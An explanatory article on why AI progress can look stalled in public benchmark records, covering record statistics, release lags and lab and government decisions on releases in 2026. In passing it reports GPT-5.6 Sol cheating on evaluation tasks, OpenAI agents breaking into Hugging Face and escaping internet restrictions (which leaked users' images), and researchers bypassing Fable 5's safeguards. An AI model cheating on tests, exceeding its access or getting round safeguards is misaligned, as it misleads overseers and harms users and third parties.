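# How irregular releases and unreleased models can make AI progress look stalled

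## What is an AI stall, and which data show one?

An AI stall is a period in which the most capable AI systems stop getting better, or seem to. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data to write, reason, produce code and carry out long tasks by operating software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest ones. Anyone who says progress has stalled is relying on some public record of how good the models were at different dates, so it matters how that record was made and what it leaves out.

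A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. Companies number their models in generations and usually release smaller updates, called point releases, between them. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed before the end of that year, and GPT-6 Astra came about thirteen months after GPT-5. The company chooses these numbers, and they don't measure capability. Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics questions or programming tasks.

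### From training to a published score

A model's development has several dates besides its release. The main training run comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge and skill through a long computation. Shorter rounds of training then make the model usable, and employees start working with some version of it around that time. Companies seldom publish the dates of the main run or of first internal use, so outsiders can often only estimate the latest date by which a model existed. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, before the model's release that summer. OpenAI had supplied the final version for the evaluation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, such an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The finished model therefore probably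 existed by the middle of June, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer.

Announcement and limited access come next, in either order. METR's testers could use Sol before the public could, and their post had made the model's name public by 26 June. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists Sol's general release as 9 July in its table of models and scores. Sol's release lag (the time between a model becoming usable inside its company and its release to the public) was at least thirteen days, and more likely three weeks or longer.

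A model's first independent score usually comes last. METR started testing Sol early but never got a score it would stand behind, because it caught Sol cheating on test tasks more often than any public model it had run in the same setup. METR measures the length of task a model can manage. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on METR's work, puts Sol's result at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the testers drop the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Epoch AI did have a score for Sol in the data it used on 1 September.

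Public charts normally plot a model at its general release date. Epoch AI and METR both do this, regardless of when the model was scored. Each point therefore appears somewhat later than the date the capability first existed. The last few weeks of a chart can also look flat because testers have not finished scoring the newest models.

People who follow AI through academic journals get an even older picture. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) collected 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. In the 12,668 papers where this was possible, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. At the index's current pace of 14 points a year, 10.45 points is roughly nine months of frontier progress, though some of the gap arises because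 researchers test a cheaper version of the best model rather than an old model. The size of the gap is also uncertain because most papers don't give the test date, which had to be estimated. Among the 746 papers that do give it, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. The delay between testing and publication adds to both figures. About half of the abstracts also state their conclusions as being about "AI" in general.

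### How test results become one number per model

A single benchmark can track progress only for a while. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%, so it separates models only in the middle range, and new models soon leave that range behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by joining about 40 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability number, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, the slope being how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score then follows an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

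score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On an invented benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model with capability 140 should score about 12%, one with 150 should score 50%, and one with 160 about 88%. Models at 180 and 190 would both score above 99%, so the benchmark would no longer separate them. Epoch AI searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. This method can compare two models that haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models link them, just as chess ratings can compare players who have never met.

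The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). Scores can still be uncertain by several points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in the data of 1 September 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8.

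In the same data, the record ECI had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

The table behind that figure also contains a flat stretch. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and no model released from then until 13 August, when the table ends, beat it. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over those nine weeks is about 2.5 points. That is less than the margin of error on Fable 5's score, so the pause was weak evidence of a stall. The pause soon ended. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

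Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra a score of 61 on another composite index, the Intelligence Index, the same as Sol's and five points below Fable 5.1's. Someone who followed only OpenAI's models on that index would have seen no progress from this release, even though it set a record on the ECI. A rising index also doesn't settle every complaint that people call a stall. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

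Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, which adds the company's internal benchmarks and covers some models it has not released. Because the two indexes use different sets of tests, their scales differ, and an AECI of 160 does not necessarily mean the same capability as an ECI of 160.

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task. The model mostly succeeds on the short tasks and mostly fails on the long ones, and METR fits a falling S-curve to its chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon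 therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model typically works several times faster than a person on the ones it completes.

The horizon has grown exponentially, so METR gives its pace as a doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated this at 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. In October, Metavert used METR's data to estimate 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new measurements of public models and adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

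The doubling time can be estimated more reliably than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is reassuring, because the growth of the horizons matters more than their level for identifying a stall.

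Equal multiples of the time horizon can also require unequal improvements in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task difficulty for AI systems hardly changes as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models that improved at a steady rate would pass quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down.

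METR warns that its time-horizon series is also not a complete record of the most capable models, and lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a figure. It also says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had before the November update. When Metavert checked METR's page on 6 October, the last logged addition dated from 8 May, and the ECI record holder had changed at least twice in those five months. A flat line over that summer would have reflected METR's workload and the limits of its tasks. Epoch AI's table has no row for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose early version has the longest horizon on METR's page, about 17 hours.

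### Two claims in one word

The public ECI and METR's chart both describe the public frontier, meaning the best capability among models outsiders can use at a given date. The internal frontier is the best capability among all models that exist at that date, including those used only inside the companies that built them. It can never be lower than the public frontier, because it includes released models. A person who writes that AI has stalled may mean that the public frontier has stopped rising, which the charts can more or less confirm. They may instead mean that the internal frontier has stopped rising, which is a claim about research inside companies that the charts don't measure.

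Suppose there is only one AI company. It finishes a model with a score of 100 in December, releases it in January, and releases nothing more until September. The table shows what happens through July if its researchers keep adding a point a month, and what happens if they instead stop making progress in January.

| Month | Public frontier | Internal frontier if research continues | Internal frontier if research stops |
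|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| March | 100 | 103 | 101 |
| May | 100 | 105 | 101 |
| July | 100 | 107 | 101 |

An observer who says in July that the public frontier has not moved for six months is right under both assumptions. The further claim that research has stopped is true only under the second, and the public column up to July can't show which assumption holds. The September release provides evidence, because the company can release its August model, which scores 108, if research has continued, but nothing above 101 if it has stopped. The first case is an apparent stall, a flat stretch in public data during which the internal frontier kept rising.

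Public releases can also hide a real stall. A company with a stock of unreleased models could keep raising the public frontier for months after its research had stopped making progress.

In the summer of 2026, the public frontier looked much like the public column in the table. The internal frontier must have been higher, at least towards the end of the flat stretch, because OpenAI had to finish GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. How much the internal frontier rose in June and July is harder to establish, because even outsiders with unusual access can publish little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The published figures are rough. Metavert reports that, for February and March 2026, METR put the public frontier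 at a time horizon of about 12 hours and judged that the companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more.

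## Why does steady progress look like a staircase in record scores?

Even if research advanced by the same amount every day, public charts of record scores would still have flat stretches, because a record changes only when a new score beats it.

Charts of AI progress usually show a record series, the best score achieved up to each date. If model i has the score S_i and comes out on date t_i, the series is

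M(t) = the highest S_i among all models with t_i ≤ t

Statisticians call this a running maximum. It can jump or stay where it is, but it never falls. Epoch AI's table contains 17 new records in the 1,183 days between GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 and Claude Fable 5's on 9 June 2026, so the record stayed the same on more than 98% of those days. On most dates, then, it is true that AI has set no new record lately, whatever the pace of research.

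### Regular releases

Suppose that the internal frontier rises at a constant rate of r points a year, and that a company releases its best model at regular intervals of T years, each time after a release lag of d years. (A real internal frontier also moves in steps, because a training run has either finished or not. With a straight line, any flat stretch in the public record must come from the releases.)

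On release day, the new public model is the one that led inside the company d years earlier, so the public record is r × d points behind the internal frontier. The record then stands still while the internal frontier keeps rising, and just before the next release the shortfall has grown to r × (d + T). On average, half an interval has passed since the last release, so

average shortfall = r × (d + T/2)

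A realistic value for r is 15 points a year. In an analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found about that rate for the period after April 2024, and its more recent figure is 14. Suppose the company releases a model every four months with a lag of two months. If its internal frontier was at 100 on 1 November, the model it releases on 1 January scores 100, but its researchers already have one at 102.5. By the end of April they have one at 107.5, and the public record is still 100. On 1 May the record jumps to 105, the internal level on 1 March. The public record is therefore between 2.5 and 7.5 points behind the internal frontier, and 5 points behind on average.

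When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, the best public model in this example could on average manage tasks half as long as the best internal one could.

The interval between releases causes the flat stretches, while the lag before each release only makes the whole staircase later. A company that released a slightly better model every day, each two months old, would produce a straight public line 2.5 points below the internal one. Neither the interval nor the lag changes how fast the public record rises over many years, although a line fitted to a few steps can be misleading.

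### Irregular releases and the inspection paradox

Companies don't release models on a fixed schedule, and irregular gaps increase the average shortfall even if the number of releases a year stays the same. If a company alternates between gaps of one month and seven months, the average gap is still four months. But a random date has a seven-in-eight chance of falling in a long gap, so the gap around it averages 6.25 months. The average time since the last release is therefore 3.1 months, compared with 2 months on a regular four-month schedule.

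Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Bus passengers know it well: if buses come every ten minutes on average but irregularly, the average passenger waits more than five minutes, because more passengers arrive during the long gaps than during the short ones. For releases, the general rule is

average time since the last release = (T/2) × (1 + v²)

where T is now the average gap and v is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Regular gaps have v = 0, which gives back T/2.

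A common model of irregular events is the Poisson process, in which a release is equally likely on every day, no matter when the last one was. The gaps follow an exponential distribution, which has v = 1, and the average time since the last release is a full T. The average shortfall becomes r × (d + T). With the same 15 points a year, four-month average gap and two-month lag, the shortfall is 7.5 points instead of 5, even though the company releases as many models and its researchers work as fast.

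Long gaps are also fairly common in this model. The chance that a given gap exceeds a year is e^(−12/4), or 5%. Because a Poisson process is memoryless, a gap that has already lasted twelve months lasts another four on average, so gaps of more than a year average sixteen months. That is four times the overall average, so these gaps take up about 20% of the calendar, and a random date has about a 20% chance of falling inside one.

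Most people inside one of these long gaps don't know it yet. On a random date, there is only a 5% chance that the last release was more than a year ago. Another 15% of dates fall in gaps that will last more than a year but haven't yet. Articles asking whether AI has stalled are also more likely to appear after months without news than in the week after a record, so published discussion probably comes from long gaps even more often than these percentages suggest.

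### Lucky scores

So far we have assumed that scores are exact. Real scores contain errors, because a benchmark is a limited sample of problems and a model may happen to do well or badly on it. The model at the top of a noisy ranking is probably good but probably also lucky, so its score tends to be too high for its ability. This effect is called the winner's curse, and it persists in a record series because a lucky score remains the record until another model beats it.

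Suppose a model with a true capability of 150 scores 153. A later model whose score matches its true capability has to be more than three points better to set a record, and at 15 points a year, those three points take 73 days. In general, if capability grows by r points a year, an error of e points in the record holder's favour adds e/r years to the flat stretch. Models released during this time can be as good as the record holder, or slightly better, and still score below the record, so progress looks stalled.

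The effect grows with the number of models near the top. If five models are equally good and their errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five scores will be 2.3 points too high on average, which is equal to about eight weeks of progress. A sixth model of the same ability has only one chance in six of beating all five. The errors in the index are about this size. The 90% ranges in Epoch AI's table imply a standard error of a little under 1 point for o1 and about 2 points for Claude Fable 5.

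Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also inflate scores by optimising their models for particular benchmarks, and that they may choose flattering results for their own reports. It reduces the second problem by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Any remaining inflation raises the bar for the next model, just as a lucky score does. The index also requires at least four benchmark results for each model, so a model with three excellent results can't set a record until it has a fourth.

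### How many records would there be without progress?

A record series can also suggest progress where there is none, because enough attempts will produce new records by chance. K. N. Chandler began the statistical study of such records in 1952 with *The Distribution and Frequency of Record Values*.

Imagine n models whose scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. There is then no trend. The last model is as likely as any other to have the highest score, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, as Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, explain by comparing the scores to shuffled sticks of different lengths. The first model always counts as a record, the second is one with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and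 so on. The expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

For 20 models, the expected number of records is about 3.6. The first five models account for 2.3 of those, and another 20 models after the first 20 would add only 0.7. A chart of this series would rise quickly and then flatten, so a reader could easily conclude that the field progressed fast and then stalled, even though it never improved.

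The probability that the first score is still unbeaten after n models is 1/n. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the average wait for a second record is infinite, even though the second model has a 50% chance of setting it.

Sports have the same problem. *Evolution of athletic records* (2007) derives formulas showing that records keep improving even if athletes' performance stays constant, because more people have competed. Its analysis of world records found true improvement in only 20 to 50% of the disciplines. The size of an improvement is therefore better evidence of progress than a new record alone. Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* discusses weather records and shows how to test a series for randomness by counting its records. If the count is far above the harmonic sum, the series probably has a trend.

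The capabilities index passes this test easily. It covered 168 models when Epoch AI counted its leaders in the summer of 2026. If 168 scores arrived in random order, they would set 5.7 records on average, but there have been 18 from GPT-4 onwards. The excess is more striking because many of the 168 are small models that never had a chance of leading.

Ballerini and Resnick (1985) adapted the theory to sports records in improving populations. In their model, the nth score is

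X_n = Y_n + c × n

where c is the steady improvement from one attempt to the next and Y_n is a random part with the same distribution every time. The chance of a record no longer shrinks towards zero. For c above zero it settles at a constant level, provided that Y_n has a finite average, so records keep coming indefinitely. The model has some practical support: Franke and colleagues point to earlier work in which a version of it, with normally distributed temperatures and a linear warming trend, described the record temperatures at European and American weather stations.

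The exact chance of a record is hard to calculate for most distributions. It is simple for the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. If c is measured in units of that distribution's scale, the long-run chance that an attempt sets a record is

p = 1 − e^(−c)

When c is small, this is close to c, so halving the rate of improvement roughly halves the number of records. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) also finds an approximately linear relation when the random part is exponentially distributed.

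The formula applies to AI releases if Y_n is the error in a score. The table assumes progress of 15 points a year, errors with a standard deviation of 2 points (a Gumbel scale of 1.56), and evenly spaced releases.

| Time between releases | Progress per release | Chance that a release sets a record | Records per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.0 points | 96% | 2.9 |
| 1 month | 1.25 points | 55% | 6.6 |
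| 1 week | 0.29 points | 17% | 8.8 |

More frequent releases produce more records, but with diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the number can't exceed 9.6 a year, or one every 38 days, however many models companies release. Records also come at irregular intervals, even when releases are regular. With a release each month, the chance that the next three all fail to beat the current record is 9%. The public would then see at least four months without a new record, even though the company improved by 1.25 points every month.

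In the Gumbel case, whether one release sets a record is independent of whether the previous one did. For the other distributions that Franke and colleagues simulated, two records in a row were rarer than independence would predict. The winner's curse should produce this pattern, because a record score is probably inflated by luck, which makes it harder for the next release to beat.

### The gaps and steps in the ECI record series

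The table below shows the staircase in Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026. It lists every model, starting with GPT-4, that had the highest ECI on its release date. Where a company released two such models on the same day, the table includes only the higher-scoring one.

| Record holder | Release date | ECI | Days since previous record | Step in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | – | – |
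| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 352 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 40 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 34 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 38 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 84 | 6.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 96 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 104 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 16 | 2.4 |
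| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 55 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 58 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 | 3.2 |
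| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 | 0.8 |
| No new record by 13 August 2026 | – | – | 65 so far | – |

These gaps show the inspection paradox. GPT-4's lead is one of the 17 completed gaps, but it covers 30% of the days. The average gap is 70 days, while the gap around a random date averages 149 days. The median gap is 49 days, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the changes at the top have become faster and the jumps smaller. Recent jumps are smaller than those of o1-mini and o1, but most are larger than the four that followed GPT-4.

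After o1, the record stood still for 104 days, and then two new records followed within 16 days of each other. This could have looked like a stall in March 2025 and a burst in late April. Over the full 120 days from o1 to o3, though, the record rose by 4.4 points, close to the 4.6 expected from the current trend of 14 points a year.

The record stayed flat during this stretch even though Epoch AI's table lists 12 models that came out between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 141.8, less than a point below o1, a difference well within the margin of error. A better model, o3, had also been announced. Epoch AI gives its publication date as 20 December 2024, three days after o1's release, but the public couldn't use it until April. The version released in April may have differed from the one announced in December, but this is still good evidence that the internal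 frontier was above the public record for much of the 104 days.

Model dates differ between versions of the data, which changes both the length of the gap and which models set records. Epoch AI's count of days at the top gives o1 a lead of 98 days, which implies a date of 25 March for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older table, with Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April, which lengthens the gap to 113 days and puts o3 only a week later. That table also has Gemini 1.5 Pro setting a record in May 2024, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet never leads. The newer data assigns the same Gemini score to a version from September 2024, when it was too low to be a record.

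Scores also change, because new results can shift Epoch AI's estimates of old models. GPT-5.5 Pro has scored 159.4, 161.3 and 161.7 in three versions of the data. The staircase in the table is therefore a reconstruction that differs somewhat from what people following the index saw at the time.

These shifts matter because most of the steps are small. Of the 17 steps, four are smaller than one point, and only those to o1-mini and o1 are large enough that the 90% ranges of the old and new record holders don't overlap. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that several leads would last longer if the increase had to be statistically significant.

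The flat stretch in the summer of 2026 is a good example. Twenty models in the table came out between Claude Fable 5's release and 13 August, and two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored within 1.5 points of Fable 5. In the data behind Epoch AI's count of leaders, Fable 5 scored 161.0 and never held the record, because GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.3. If the same were true in the September data, a difference of less than one point in one model's score would have moved the start of the flat stretch back to 23 April and made it 112 days long by 13 August instead of 65.

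The simple model of steady progress fits the details of the series less well. Since o1-mini, the gaps between records have averaged 53 days, with a standard deviation of about 26. The two would be about equal in a Poisson process, so records have come more regularly than such a process predicts. The time since the last record averaged 32 days over this period, which lowers the public record by only about 1.2 points at a rate of 14 points a year. A release lag of two months would lower it by another 2.3. The worked example, with its shortfall of 5 to 7.5 points, better describes one company that releases three models a year than the whole industry.

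Steady progress should also produce larger steps after longer gaps, but the data since o1-mini hardly show this. The correlation between gap and step is about 0.3, and it becomes slightly negative if o1 is left out. Measurement error could explain much of the mismatch, since 53 days of progress at the trend rate is about 2 points, barely more than the error in a typical score. Several companies of unequal strength also take turns holding the record, whereas the theory is based on a single frontier. The theory predicts the existence and rough length of flat stretches better than the size of the next step.

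The most recent step was close to the prediction. Epoch AI's trend line, which uses record holders only up to Claude Fable 5 in June, reaches 164.5 on 13 August, two points above the record on that date. The line rises from about 165 to 166 during September, and GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166.

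## Why do labs release models at irregular times, or not at all?

The calculations above treated release dates as regular or random. In practice, a company chooses each date within the limits of its training schedule, safeguards and computing capacity, and sometimes a government overrules its choice. If the company holds back a finished model, the public frontier stands still but research can go on. Postponing or interrupting training slows the internal frontier too.

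### Training schedules and pauses

A company can't release a model before training has finished, and training runs differ in length and start at uneven intervals. Anthropic planned to begin the main training run of its next model in November 2026, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the run would start in January instead. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the delay is at least six weeks. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The delay lengthens the wait for that model's release, but the public may not notice until well into 2027.

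OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which the company published on 20 July 2026, describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, so it paused access to the model and wrote new tests.

The next interruption was larger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. On 7 August, it concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused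 reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

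Within weeks, a further pause covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites TechCrunch and reports that the pause came after a series of security incidents. In one, an agent exploited a hole in OpenAI's internet restrictions to reach public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images.

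All of these pauses are too short to show up in public scores. If progress stopped completely for two weeks, scores would fall about half a point behind the current ECI trend of 14 points a year. A six-week stop would put them 1.6 points behind, still less than the margin of error on a top model's score. The real losses were probably smaller, because most research continued.

### Safeguards and serving cost

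Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a company keeping a finished model from the public. Anthropic saw signs of unusually strong abilities early in the model's training. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely, which they began doing on 24 February. On 7 April, Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026) and announced that it would not release the model generally.

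Anthropic delayed the wider release of Mythos Preview mainly because the model was skilled at hacking. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers found them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, did not require any of this, so an outsider could not have predicted the delay from the policy.

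Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models of this class to everyone. Two months later, Nolan (2026) reported the release of Claude Fable 5 in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. It came out on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's employees started using Mythos Preview. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so the public version is less useful for some work than the underlying model.

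Serving cost is another reason to wait, because a model that a lab can afford to run for a few thousand employees may be too expensive to run for millions of customers. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview for its partners at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 for the same amounts. Even at that price, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge for it separately until it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). OpenAI had a similar problem in September, when heavy use of Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

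In these two cases, a capacity shortage restricted who could use a model after launch. It may also have delayed launches, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence on safeguards.

### Governments and the public frontier

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

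The letter gave no details of the security concern, so the known reasons come mostly from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that a narrow way around a model's safeguards should not be grounds for recalling it, and warned that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

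A record series can't show this withdrawal because it includes the scores of all models ever released. The public frontier includes only the models people can use on a given date. The two are equal as long as every model stays available. The table compares them using Epoch AI's scores from September 2026.

| Dates in 2026 | Best model open to the public | Public frontier | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
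| 23 April to 8 June | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 161.7 |
| 9 to 12 June | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| 13 to 30 June | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 162.5 |
| 1 July to 13 August | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.5 |

The public frontier fell by 0.8 points for 18 full days while the record stayed flat. This drop is well within the margin of error, and there is no drop in the older data that puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Fable 5. But the record would also have stayed flat if the government had withdrawn the ten best models, so a chart of records can't show whether the public still has access to what it had before.

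On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two smaller models to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this limit, and that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. The Next Web (2026) described the release as the first by an American company under a government-managed access list, with officials approving customers one at a time. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review before release.

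General release followed on 9 July. Because Sol scored slightly below Fable 5 on the ECI, the delay did not change the date of any record. If Sol had scored a couple of points higher, the government's request would have moved a record from June to July.

Release dates can also depend on the country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law. Nine others had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

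Few of these delays affected the best model at the time. The UK never had to wait for a model that led the ECI. The EU waited once, for the Claude 3 Opus web app, which arrived 71 days late. European developers could still use the model through Anthropic's API from the start.

That delay alone changes the record series. It moved the app's European launch to May 2024, but in Epoch AI's September data GPT-4 Turbo had already overtaken Claude 3 Opus on 9 April, so Claude 3 Opus never set a record for Europeans who used only chat apps. If GPT-4 Turbo reached Europe on time, GPT-4's record lasted 392 days there, compared with 352 in the US.

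GovAI found no publicly released model that the companies delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security decisions may now limit Europeans' access to frontier models more than European regulation does.

### Rivals and private use

A lab can bring a release forward in response to a rival's launch. The evidence is mostly circumstantial, because companies seldom say that a competitor influenced their timing. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, 22 days after Google took the lead by launching Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. In late 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro took the record. A company with a nearly finished model could respond this quickly, but irregular releases would also produce some short gaps by chance.

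Companies are more open about this pressure when they slow down. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. 凤凰网 reports that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want shared safety standards partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Earlier in September, Altman had talked to employees about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies.

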